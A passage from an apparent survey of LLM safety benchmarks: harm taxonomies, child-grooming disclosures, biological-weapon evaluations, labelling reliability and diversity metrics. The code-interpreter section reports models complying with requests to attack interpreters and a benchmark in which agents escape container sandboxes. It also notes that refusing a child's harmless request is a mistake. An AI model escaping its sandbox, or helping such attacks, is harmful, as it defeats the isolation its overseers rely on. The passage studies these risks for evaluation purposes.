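These conversations have a child as the user, so they test something different from an intent label for grooming, which describes an adult who wants help grooming a child. A child who is being groomed may mention it while asking about something else. That request isn't harmful, and a model would be wrong to refuse it.

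Egal and Taskin searched 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks for a category that would cover such a disclosure. They could reliably code 144 of the 174 category definitions. Of these, 104 describe what the model produces, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. None describes harm that another person is doing to the user. They also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 answers contained the open, non-leading follow-up question that guidance on interviewing children recommends. The chatbots did best with the most explicit case, in which a child said a friend was being abused and wanted to keep it secret, and all six recognised the harm. The test was small and the researchers scored the answers themselves, but these limits don't affect the finding about the category definitions.

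### Harms that researchers leave out

Red-teaming datasets also cover child exploitation thinly because testers avoid parts of it. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, and a successful test could produce some. CAREBench has no prompts that ask for this material and leaves that testing to other evaluations, which is one reason its prompts concentrate on manipulation, impersonation and isolation.

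Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, present Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that looks for prompts a model passes about half the time. For harmful requests, they adopted the AILuminate hazard categories but dropped child sexual exploitation for ethical reasons. They also dropped intellectual property and specialised advice because these didn't suit what they were measuring.

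They drew their requests from three existing benchmarks and found that none covered privacy or self-harm as AILuminate defines them, so they wrote 30 prompts to fill those gaps. For child exploitation, they instead removed five requests that a language model had flagged as abuse material. The final pool has 875 requests, so the small number removed suggests that the source benchmarks contained very little such material.

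Wang and colleagues state the exclusion openly, and there are good reasons for it, but it means that a model's score for refusing harmful requests includes no deliberate test of grooming. If someone builds a new collection from several datasets that left the domain out, the category will also be nearly empty there, and the new documentation may not explain why.

Some datasets do cover child sexual exploitation. Franco's list has a sub-category for abuse material and sexualisation, which the study tested, though Franco published only the openings of selected harmful answers. AILuminate also covers child sexual exploitation, with as many prompts as for any other hazard.

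### Biological weapons

In TRIDENT, "Biological Weapon Manufacturing" is a single sub-category, alongside others for nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and "nanoweapons". Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate don't subdivide biological weapons either. Both include them, with anthrax as the example, in a category that also covers chemical, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons.

One cell is enough to check whether a model refuses an obvious request, but it is much less useful for judging whether an answer would help anyone. AILuminate's guidance allows a model to give generic, high-level information but not uncommon knowledge or a plan of action assembled from public information. In biology, someone without specialist training may be unable to tell permitted answers from prohibited ones. Writing the prompts also takes specialist knowledge, and TRIDENT's requests come from a model with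 8 billion parameters, which probably can't generate the requests a specialist would make.

Expert evaluations divide the subject differently. The biology part of WMDP, a widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions across several technical areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes these as a proxy for dual-use risk, meaning risk from knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses. A high score shows that a model knows the material, but not that it would help with a weapon or that its help would be sufficient.

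*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents, which can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. Its designers recommend that tasks correspond to individual steps on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole path. If pᵢ is the chance of completing step i once the earlier steps are done, the chance of completing all k steps is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

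Suppose a model completes each of four steps 90% of the time and a fifth 10% of the time. Its average over the five steps is 74%, but its chance of completing all five is below 7%. Unlike a single score for biological weapons, separate scores would show the weak step and how much the danger could grow if a later model improved at that step alone. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a benchmark usually tests each step separately, and success at one may depend on how well the model did the one before.

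Tasks like these are also hard to label by intent. ABC-Bench measures dual-use capabilities, and the same laboratory task may be routine work for a vaccine researcher, so someone judging only the text might well label it benign. The benchmark also tests what a model can do rather than whether it will comply, which is what a refusal dataset tests.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) divides misuse by stage, from an adversary's point of view, and grades answers on a scale from refusal to help with an entire harmful workflow. Its researchers argue that an earlier framework, Biothreat Benchmark Generation, uses realistic tasks but has no explicit scale for how much an answer increases the danger. They also insist on separating help with design on a computer from carrying out the biological work. A graded scale is more informative than a label of "harmful" or "not harmful", since two answers that both count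 as failures may differ greatly in how much they help.

Developers and governments often keep the most detailed question sets private, partly because the questions themselves can be hazardous. A list of precise questions, arranged by stage, would show a reader which steps matter and what to find out about each. ABC-Bench's design principles therefore include minimizing such information hazards. A more finely divided list reveals more, though this is hardly a concern with labels for forgery or defamation.

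The other reason, which applies to any test, is that developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, and the scores then stop meaning much. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts confidential for this reason and publishes only a tenth of its practice set. If that sample is evenly divided, it has about 100 prompts on indiscriminate weapons, or roughly 20 for each of the five kinds. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues likewise hold back part of their prompt pool for later checks.

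Secrecy makes published datasets a poor guide to how thoroughly developers test their models for biological weapons risks. A developer whose public taxonomy has one category for these weapons may have hundreds of private questions about them, or none. Outsiders can't compare the coverage of the private sets, and they have to trust the developer's summary of the results.

### Code-interpreter abuse

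A code interpreter lets a model run the code it writes, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The code usually runs in a container, an environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Llama Guard 3 defines code-interpreter abuse as answers that "seek to abuse code interpreters". Its examples are denial of service (making a system unusable by exhausting its resources), container escape (getting out of the isolated environment) and privilege escalation (gaining permissions the code should not have).

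TRIDENT turns these three examples into sub-categories and adds five more, including data exfiltration, unauthorised access and malicious code injection. Several of the additions are ordinary computer crimes that don't require an interpreter. AILuminate has no category for interpreters, so such a request would probably count as hacking, an example of non-violent crime. In Franco's list, it would fall somewhere under cybersecurity. Llama Guard 4 keeps the code-interpreter abuse category but applies it only to text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page.

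Code-interpreter abuse is harder for the guard model to classify than most categories. On Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 12.5% of the safe interpreter examples, compared with 4.0% of safe examples on the general English test. The previous version flagged 67.0% of the safe interpreter examples. Many legitimate programs use a lot of memory or change permissions, so it is difficult to tell them from abuse by the code alone. The developers included borderline safe examples in the training data to reduce these mistakes.

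Meta's CyberSecEval series has tested for code-interpreter abuse since 2024. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) asked models to attack an interpreter attached to them, and they complied with 35% of the requests on average. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reused the prompts for the Llama 3 models and reported results for each type of attack, including container escape and privilege escalation. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the test design is still instructive.

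The score records whether a model complied with a clearly malicious request, not whether the attack would have worked. A model that agreed but wrote code that does nothing would still count as compliant. The researchers gave priority to a secure environment and treated refusals as an extra layer of defence, which slows attackers down and can alert a security team.

*Running in CIRCLE?* (2025) goes further by running the code in interpreters that model providers host. A judge model receives both the written answer and the result of running the code, so it can distinguish a refusal from code that ran successfully or timed out. Some of the prompts are openly malicious, while others look like everyday tasks but would put a dangerous load on the system. The second kind is hard to label by intent because the wording may not suggest an attack, and the harm becomes visible only when the code runs.

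Newer tests give the model even more access. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent can run commands inside a container and has to escape from it. A second layer of isolation surrounds the container for safety. Marchand and colleagues later updated the paper because Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the benchmark.

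| Test | What the model can do | What the result records |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | Answer a request to attack an interpreter | Whether it complies |
| CIRCLE | Run code in a hosted interpreter | Its answer and the effects of the code |
| Marchand and colleagues' benchmark | Run commands inside a container | Whether it gets out |

All three could carry a label for interpreter abuse, but they measure different things. A model that refuses every malicious request may still be able to escape from a container, and could do so while pursuing some other task, whereas one that agrees to everything may lack the ability. Only a test with a real environment can detect whether a model can escape, but a set of written requests is an easy and reasonable way to check how readily it agrees.

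A label's usefulness therefore depends on whether the test can represent the harm. One written request can test most of the harm in forging a residence permit, because the answer would contain the instructions the forger wants. For container escape, a written request can show only whether a model would attempt it. TRIDENT's eight sub-categories of interpreter abuse make its list more detailed, but its text-only requests can't show whether any of the attacks would succeed.

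## How requests are assigned to sub-categories, and how reliably

A count of forgery or grooming requests is only as accurate as the labels assigned to the requests. Researchers can write requests to fit a chosen label, ask people to label finished requests, or have a model label them. Many datasets combine these methods, and each method has its own typical error.

### Writing requests to fit a label

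With the label-first method, a researcher picks a sub-category such as forgery, describes it, and has a person or a model write matching requests. Each request keeps the label it was written for. The researcher also decides how many requests each label gets, so the sub-categories can all be the same size. CatQA, one of the datasets in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), has 550 questions, ten in each of 55 sub-categories.

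When a model writes requests for a given sub-category, the typical error is drifting into another one. A model asked to write about forgery may produce a request about buying a stolen passport, which is harmful but belongs elsewhere. A check for harmfulness won't catch this. GPT-4 wrote each harmful prompt in WildGuardTest, a common test set for guard models, from a sub-category description and a specific topic. *aiXamine* (2025) explains that three annotators then voted on whether each prompt was harmful. This vote could remove harmless prompts but could not correct the sub-category of a harmful one.

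HaloGuard also starts from labels, but uses a judge model to compare each prompt with its specification and rewrite it if it doesn't match. It skips this check for encoded prompts, which the judge can't read. Without some check like this, equal totals across a dataset's labels show only how many prompts the researcher asked for under each label.

### Tags from people

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for training guard models. Twelve annotators labelled the dataset, with at least three annotations for each item. They chose the smallest set of categories that fitted each text. If a text was harmful but matched none of the 12 core categories, they chose "Other" and wrote their own description. If they were unsure whether it was harmful, they chose "Needs Caution". The researchers later sorted the descriptions into nine finer categories, including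 malware and fraud, so the annotators could add harms that the original list had missed.

Annotators make mistakes when they are tired or when the definitions are vague, and they judge borderline cases differently. The Aegis annotators labelled whole dialogues, so a category could describe a harmful answer to an innocent question. The categories are therefore only an approximate guide to the intent of the request.

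*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) came closer to labelling intent. Six university students read difficult prompts, wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain, and rated the harm on a four-point scale. Their instructions were to infer the goal from the prompt alone, without guessing at further motives or describing the jailbreak tactic. They could also flag a prompt as too unclear to label. The researchers removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mostly because of these flags. In a dataset without that option, the flagged prompts would have labels that users could not distinguish from more certain ones.

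The students took a median of 57 seconds per annotation. At that speed, one person would need over 600 hours to label Anthropic's 38,961 red-team transcripts once, and transcripts with several turns would take longer. This helps explain why early data has so few human labels. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag a sample of 1,000, and *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* later counted only 742 released transcripts with human tags, or about 1.9%, although the paper misprints the figure as 0.02%. Spread evenly over the 20 original tags, those 742 would come to about 37 transcripts per tag.

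### Tags from models

A model can tag a whole dataset quickly. It receives each request with a list of category definitions and returns a category, often in a machine-readable format. Its mistakes tend to be more systematic than a person's. If it confuses forgery with identity theft once, it will probably do so throughout the dataset, and running it again won't reveal the problem.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crimes than the other evaluators did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. These evaluators judged whether answers were safe rather than assigning categories, but a tagger that similarly missed requests on some topics would make those sub-categories look emptier than they are.

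Whether using several models helps depends on how their answers are combined. Ghosh and colleagues labeled the answers in Aegis 2.0 by asking three models for a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a list of harm categories. They took the majority verdict but kept every category that any model named. If each model independently adds a particular wrong category 10% of the time, the combined list will contain it 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time, compared with 2.8% if at least two models had to agree. Keeping every named category misses fewer real categories, but it also makes the categories appear to contain more answers than they do.

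### From topic clusters to another benchmark's hazards

With only 742 tagged transcripts, the researchers behind *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* needed another way to sort Anthropic's data. They wanted to compare it with Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline, which has five broad risk areas. They did this in four steps:

1. They took the 38 clusters from their topic-finding program, with a list of each cluster's typical words.
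2. The researchers matched each cluster by hand to a tag in the style of Anthropic's. A cluster about cocaine and other drugs became "making & smuggling drugs".
3. They matched each tag by hand to a category in Do-Not-Answer, in this case illegal drugs.
4. That category determined the broad risk area, here malicious uses.

The program groups transcripts by topic, which is often a poor guide to what the attacker is asking for. Every transcript in a cluster then gets the same label, even if the attacker asked for something different. A cluster of 166 transcripts about kidnapping and ransom was labelled "human trafficking". Another, with 445 transcripts about Donald Trump and other politicians, was labelled "misinformation", although some of those attackers may have wanted an insult or a joke.

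The researchers checked their mapping against the human tags, using only the first tag where a transcript had several. Agreement was strong for malicious uses, information hazards and discrimination, but poor for misinformation and for harms from interacting with a chatbot. They dropped the two areas with poor agreement, which left 24,017 transcripts, or 62% of the dataset.

This check gives some support for the broad labels that survived, but very little for the 38 topics. The researchers converted the human tags with the same hand-made table they used for the clusters, so a mistake in the table would affect both and wouldn't lower the agreement. They also compared the labels at the level of the five broad areas. Kidnapping and trafficking both count as malicious uses, so the mislabelled kidnapping cluster would count as correct.

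### Converting one taxonomy into another

Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they built the pool of 875 harmful requests for Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, because their sources used different categories. They converted 494 labels mechanically, by matching each source category to one in their version of the AILuminate list. The other 381 requests had no usable category, so they used a language model, deepseek-chat, to classify them. These were the 360 from AdvBench, a set of machine-written harmful requests, and 21 from HarmBench's catch-all class. Nine requests fitted no category, so the researchers left them unlabelled.

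Converting one dataset's categories to another's by a fixed rule is consistent, but it works only if the categories correspond. HarmBench puts chemical and biological weapons in the same class as drugs, while AILuminate treats drug offences as non-violent crime. A rule that maps the whole HarmBench class to one AILuminate category will mislabel some of the requests unless someone divides them first.

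For the 381 requests that the model classified, Wang and colleagues report "96.1% high-confidence", or about 366 labels. The rating presumably comes from the model itself. A person should check the other 15 or so requests first. The 96.1% isn't an accuracy rate, because a model that misapplies a definition can be wrong every time and still give high confidence ratings. To estimate accuracy, someone would need to label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. If 90 out of 100 labels matched, the accuracy would be about 90%, give or take six percentage points.

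Even whether a request counts as harmful may depend on the policy used to judge it. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of cases where WildGuard's labels flipped under a single moderation standard. Some flips involved harmless prompts with alarming words, and others involved borderline requests that the two policies treat differently. The paper attributes many of the flips to the policies' different definitions rather than to careless annotators.

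### How often annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This can be high by chance if nearly all items belong to one class. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's κ extends this to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's α is a related measure that also works for ratings on a scale.

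Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's judgements of harm in counselling dialogues matched one annotator's 86.8% of the time and another's 80.0%. But κ was lower for the first annotator (0.327) than for the second (0.387), because the formula implies chance agreement of about 80% with the first and 67% with the second. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures because κ can be low when one label dominates, even if the judges usually agree.

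Annotators' agreement on harmfulness is usually moderate. Three annotators labelled 1,725 prompt–response pairs for *WildGuard* (2024), and Fleiss's κ was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 for whether the response was, and 0.72 for whether the model had refused. These figures don't measure agreement on sub-categories. Ferrao and colleagues also found a κ of 0.55 for harmfulness, on prompts they had selected because classifiers were unsure about them.

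The best-known datasets with human category labels are less informative about reliability. Ghosh and colleagues put agreement in Aegis 2.0 at "approximately 74%", but don't say which statistic this is, or whether it measures agreement on the categories or only on safe versus unsafe. If it is raw agreement, κ would be a mediocre 0.48 with two equally common labels, or a fairly good 0.73 or so with 24 equally common ones.

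*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a dataset for which 70 crowdworkers considered 14 kinds of harm one by one. The researchers accepted a batch of labels only if agreement in the inspected sample reached 90%. This quality-control threshold could be easy to meet for a rare harm. If a category applies to 5% of items, two people who each assign it at random to 5% of them will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.

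Averages can also hide large differences between categories. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harms to disabled people, κ for whether an answer was harmful averaged 0.31 but was only 0.09 in the "Pity" category. Annotators agreed much more on which type of disability a prompt involved (α = 0.86) than on how harmful it was (α = 0.63). This suggests that a descriptive label can be easier to apply than a judgement of harm, so narrower sub-categories aren't necessarily less reliable. In *IndicSafe* (2026), agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators varied less, from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

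Most of these category figures measure whether annotators agree that something within a category is harmful, not whether they would put it in that category. For example, in *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos labelled by experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo, a video received no category if they agreed that it was harmful but not on the kind of harm.

*ToVo* (2024) offers a rare comparison of broad categories with their own sub-categories. It gives the percentage of cases in which its model matched labels from OpenAI's moderation system:

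| Broad category | Agreement | Sub-category | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 73.7% | Threatening | 86.5% |
| Hate | 88.1% | Threatening | 84.5% |
| Self-harm | 98.3% | Intent | 100.0% |
| Self-harm | 98.3% | Instructions | 95.2% |
| Sexual | 87.8% | Minors | 93.4% |
| Violence | 91.8% | Graphic | 89.6% |

Agreement is higher for three of the sub-categories and lower for the other three, so there is no sign that finer labels are consistently less reliable. This evidence is weak, though, because both sets of labels come from models and raw percentage agreement overstates reliability for rare sub-categories.

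Low error rates matter more when sub-categories are small. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 fraud requests and 20 forgery requests, and a tagger mislabels 2% of the fraud requests as forgery but correctly labels 18 of the 20 forgery requests. The forgery sub-category will contain 38 requests, more than half of them about fraud. The tagger labels about 98% of these requests correctly, but a score for forgery would mostly measure how the language model handles fraud.

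Annotators can also agree on most items and still mark very different numbers of them as harmful. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt–response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. They could have disagreed on as few as 58 pairs, under 6% of the total, but a dataset using the first person's labels would have 56% more harmful examples than one using the second's.

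Published labels often hide such disagreements. For their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues counted the Aegis items marked "Needs Caution" as safe. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) used the same dataset but took a majority vote and counted ties as unsafe. Both rules are defensible, but someone who downloads only the final labels can't tell which items were borderline.

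### When the guard's own policy is the standard

A guard model can lose marks for correct answers if a benchmark's labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* tried to measure how often this happened by reviewing 1,420 apparent errors from two rounds of testing in English against the guard's constitution, the written policy that also guided its training data. The reviewer classified each one as a genuine error, a benchmark mislabel, or a controversial case that the policy didn't settle.

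The reviewers judged 731 cases (51.5%) to be mislabels, 648 (45.6%) to be genuine errors and 41 (2.9%) to be controversial. They agreed with the guard on 77% of the prompts that were labeled harmful in the benchmark but that the guard classified as safe, and on only 3% of those labeled safe that it classified as harmful. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 false alarms. Correcting the mislabels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

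Some of the corrections are convincing. The benchmark had labelled requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination as harmful. Other corrections depend on the policy. A Spanish query about "stalking" a photo on Facebook counted as safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a benchmark concerned with harassment might reasonably label it harmful.

The main problem is that the guard was trained on the same policy the reviewers used to judge it. Where that policy is more permissive than the benchmark's, the reviewers count a disagreement between the two policies as a benchmark error. They weren't simply defending the guard, since they agreed that nearly all of its false alarms were errors. But a permissive policy would produce the same pattern, because reviewers applying it would excuse the guard's misses and confirm its false alarms.

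Ferrao and colleagues got a more balanced result when their students relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuard's training data, without seeing the original labels. The harm label changed for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The prompts were unusually difficult, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole collection. The new labels seemed to be better, since a classifier trained on them scored an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the same prompts with the original labels.

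HaloGuard's developers also reviewed only the cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed. If both wrongly called a prompt safe, it stayed in the results as a success. Corrections could therefore remove errors from the guard's score but never add any, which makes it hard to accept the developers' claim that the corrected figures are conservative. A fairer review would include a random sample of the apparent successes, hide the guard's verdicts, and use outside reviewers who applied the benchmark's definitions as well as the guard's. The sub-categories would also need a separate check, because the developers' review covered only whether a prompt was harmful.

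### Requests that fit several sub-categories

A request to forge a residence permit in a real person's name involves both forgery and identity theft. Under the Aegis rule, an annotator could record both if neither label was enough alone. Each HaloGuard training record has one primary label, although the finished model can return several. The benchmark in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* allows only one hazard per prompt.

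Assigning each request to only one sub-category can change both the size of a sub-category and its apparent failure rate. Suppose a dataset has 100 forgery requests, of which 40 also involve identity theft. A model refuses the 60 that are only about forgery but answers 20 of the 40 that involve both. Labeling those 40 only as identity theft would shrink the forgery sub-category from 100 requests to 60 and lower its failure rate from 20% to 0%.

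| Labelling rule | Forgery | Identity theft |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery takes precedence | 20 failures in 100 (20%) | No requests |
| Identity theft takes precedence | 0 failures in 60 (0%) | 20 failures in 40 (50%) |
| Both labels allowed | 20 failures in 100 (20%) | 20 failures in 40 (50%) |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Under the first rule, the dataset seems to have no identity theft requests, and someone might write more to fill a gap that doesn't exist. Under the second, the model seems to have no problem with forgery. Allowing both labels gives the most complete information, but the columns then add up to 140 requests and 40 failures instead of the actual 100 and 20.

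A dataset can avoid this double counting by splitting a total weight of one between each request's labels. Forgery would then have a weight of 80 and identity theft 20, with 10 failures each. The totals would be right, but the forgery failure rate would fall to 12.5%, even though the model answered 20 of the 100 requests that involved forgery. It is simpler to keep all the labels and count each request once in the overall total. A tester can then look at the requests with both labels, which include every failure in this example.

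## Measuring how much of the range of harmful requests a dataset covers

Labels make it possible to measure list coverage by counting. The simplest measure is the share of a taxonomy's sub-categories that contain at least one request:

share filled = filled sub-categories / all sub-categories on the list

If coverage is the percentage of sub-categories with at least one request, a dataset with requests in 90 of 100 sub-categories scores 90%. Additional requests in the same sub-category don't change the score, so a dataset with 5,000 requests about fraud and one about forgery counts as covering both equally.

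### Measuring balance

Entropy measures how evenly a dataset spreads its requests. If pᵢ is the share of requests in sub-category i, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H, measured in bits, is 0 if all the requests are in one sub-category. It reaches its maximum, log₂ K, if all K sub-categories have the same number of requests. H is easier to interpret when converted to the effective number of categories, 2^H, which is the number of equal-sized sub-categories that would give the same entropy.

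Suppose two datasets each have 100 requests, divided among four categories: fraud, forgery, smuggling and theft. The first has 25 requests in each category. Each category contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so H is 2 bits and the effective number of categories is 4. The second has 97 requests about fraud and one in each of the other categories. Fraud contributes 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.043 bits and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.066 bits, so H is about 0.24 bits.

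| Requests per category | Share filled | Entropy | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 2 bits | 4 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.24 bits | 1.2 |

The share filled is the same for both, but the effective number shows that the uneven dataset is almost entirely about one thing.

Both measures belong to a family called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly they are distributed:

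D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0, the formula counts the filled categories. As q approaches 1, it gives 2^H, and with q = 2 it gives 1/Σpᵢ². Larger values of q give less weight to rare categories. For the uneven dataset, the results are 4, 1.18 and 1.06. The plain count is still useful when the effective number is low, because the rare categories may be the most serious ones.

None of these numbers depends on the size of the dataset. Four requests, one in each of four categories, score the same as 40,000 spread evenly across them, so a reader also needs the counts.

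### How finer labels change the figures

Splitting a category usually raises the entropy even if nobody adds a request. If pⱼ is the share of requests in broad category j and Hⱼ is the entropy within it, the entropy over the finer list is:

H_fine = H_broad + Σ pⱼHⱼ

Suppose the 25 fraud requests in the even dataset concern five types of fraud, with five requests about each. If the researcher gives each type its own sub-category, H rises from 2 to 2 + 0.25 × log₂ 5 ≈ 2.58 bits, and the effective number of categories rises from 4 to about 6, even though the requests haven't changed.

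Dividing H by its maximum, log₂ K, doesn't solve the problem. The normalised value falls from 1 to 0.86 because the list now has eight sub-categories and those for fraud are smaller than the rest. The same relabelling therefore seems to improve coverage when measured by H but reduce it when measured by the normalised value. A fair comparison needs the same list and labelling method for every dataset, which is how Wu and colleagues compared TRIDENT with six others.

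Labelling mistakes can also make a dataset look more balanced than it is. If a tagger mislabels 5% of the fraud requests in the uneven dataset and spreads them equally over the other three categories, the effective number of categories rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

Entropy also doesn't measure how different the categories are from each other. A dataset split equally among requests about forging passports, diplomas, prescriptions and permits has an entropy of 2 bits. A dataset split equally among forgery, grooming, defamation and container escape has the same entropy, though it covers a much wider range of harm. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between categories disparity, and distinguishes it from variety (the number of categories) and balance (how evenly they are filled).

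Estève and colleagues found 188 papers on language technology that measured some kind of diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Most often, researchers counted categories or averaged distances between items, and almost none measured balance alone. Estève and colleagues recommend that researchers explain why they want diversity before choosing a measure, because the right measure depends on the aim. Someone looking for sub-categories with no requests in a red-teaming dataset needs the count for each one. Entropy can show whether a few topics dominate.

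### Measures that need no labels

A researcher can also measure variety directly from the text. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the average distance between n requests is:

average distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} d(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The average distance between pairs of requests can be high even if the dataset is repetitive. If half the requests are near-copies of one fraud prompt and the other half are near-copies of one grooming prompt, about half the pairs are far apart.

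Looking at each request's nearest neighbours avoids this problem. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for methods that train a model to write attacks, estimates the density ρ of prompts around each prompt and gives that prompt a score of −ln ρ. A near-copy has close neighbours and therefore a low score. The average score estimates a continuous version of entropy, which is highest when the prompts spread evenly through the embedding space. The measure needs no taxonomy, so it can detect variety within a sub-category. But a model rewarded for high scores could also get them by writing about the same harm in strange ways.

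Measuring text similarity can also reveal duplicates that category counts miss. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of school maths problems of the same size. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in the maths sample used as its baseline.

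Golchin and Wetter conclude that each group of duplicates tests essentially one malicious intent, which can make a model look safer than it is. If a model refuses one request and 20 near-copies of it, a simple average counts 21 successes. This is a serious problem for AdvBench. The result at 0.95 is hard to dismiss, but the result at 0.85 is less clear because many of the requests share stock phrases, such as asking for a step-by-step guide. Those phrases can make two requests look alike even when they seek different things.

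Text distance is also a poor measure of differences in intent. The plain forgery request may be far from its role-play version and close to the archivist's harmless question. New jailbreak tactics can therefore greatly increase a dataset's measured variety without covering any new harm. A better way to measure the variety of intents is to summarise what each request seeks, compare the summaries, and check a sample by hand.

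### Clustering five benchmarks together

Clustering has the same limitations, although it can show broad differences between datasets. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) combined prompts from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a Gretel AI dataset. It converted the prompts to embeddings, reduced these to two dimensions, and grouped them with k-means.

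To judge the groups, they used the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is a from the others in its own cluster and b from those in the nearest other cluster, the score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the prompt fits its cluster well, and a score near 0 means it lies on a boundary between clusters. The best configuration averaged 0.47, which suggests moderately clear clusters. However, the researchers calculated the scores after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions with a method that tends to pull similar points into tight groups, so the original embeddings may be less clearly separated.

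The silhouette score supported six clusters and another method supported five. The researchers chose six, partly because the Aegis taxonomy led them to expect a larger number. They then had GPT-4 name the clusters with labels from that taxonomy. GPT-4 could have answered "Other" but never did, and the names it chose included self-harm, privacy, illegal weapons and criminal planning. Because the taxonomy influenced the number of clusters and supplied their names, the exercise was not fully independent of existing lists.

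On the map, Gretel AI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. The median prompt in each of these two datasets was over 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 characters in the other three. Some of the apparent difference in subject may therefore be a difference in length or style, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge.

Six clusters are also too few to answer most questions about sub-categories. Forgery would probably fall under criminal planning, and removing all the forgery prompts would barely change the map. Clustering is useful for spotting a dataset's main emphasis, but finding a small gap requires searching for the specific harm.

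### What merging benchmarks reveals

Labeling several datasets with one list of categories shows which categories they share and which have few samples in all of them. The dataset *RedBench* combines 37 benchmarks, with 29,362 samples in total, and labels them by 22 risk categories and 19 domains. There are 418 possible combinations of risk category and domain, so if every sample has one label of each kind, the average is about 70 samples per combination. The average doesn't show how evenly the samples are spread, and some combinations may make little sense. Common labels let a user compare which risks and domains each benchmark emphasizes, but finding repeated requests requires comparing the texts themselves.

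Sá, Senna and colleagues describe a much smaller merger in *UnifiedBench*, a student workshop paper. They combined 520 requests from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, another widely used set, then dropped 20 of JailbreakBench's requests that were already in the other two. JailbreakBench's records list earlier sources for 45 of its 100 requests, so some of the remaining 80 may be adaptations of older requests.

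The merged dataset keeps all 520 AdvBench requests, including the near-copies that Golchin and Wetter found, and these requests make up 64% of it. Removing duplicates between datasets doesn't remove the repetition within a source such as AdvBench.

The datasets also used different categories. AdvBench had none, HarmBench had seven, and JailbreakBench had ten. Sá and colleagues drew up seven new categories and merged several old ones. JailbreakBench has ten requests in each of its categories, so its effective number of categories is 10, the maximum for that list. Under the new list, that number can't be more than 7, although the requests haven't changed.

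In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found further problems that are not visible in totals. They checked each language separately against six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. The datasets included labelled social media posts as well as harmful prompts.

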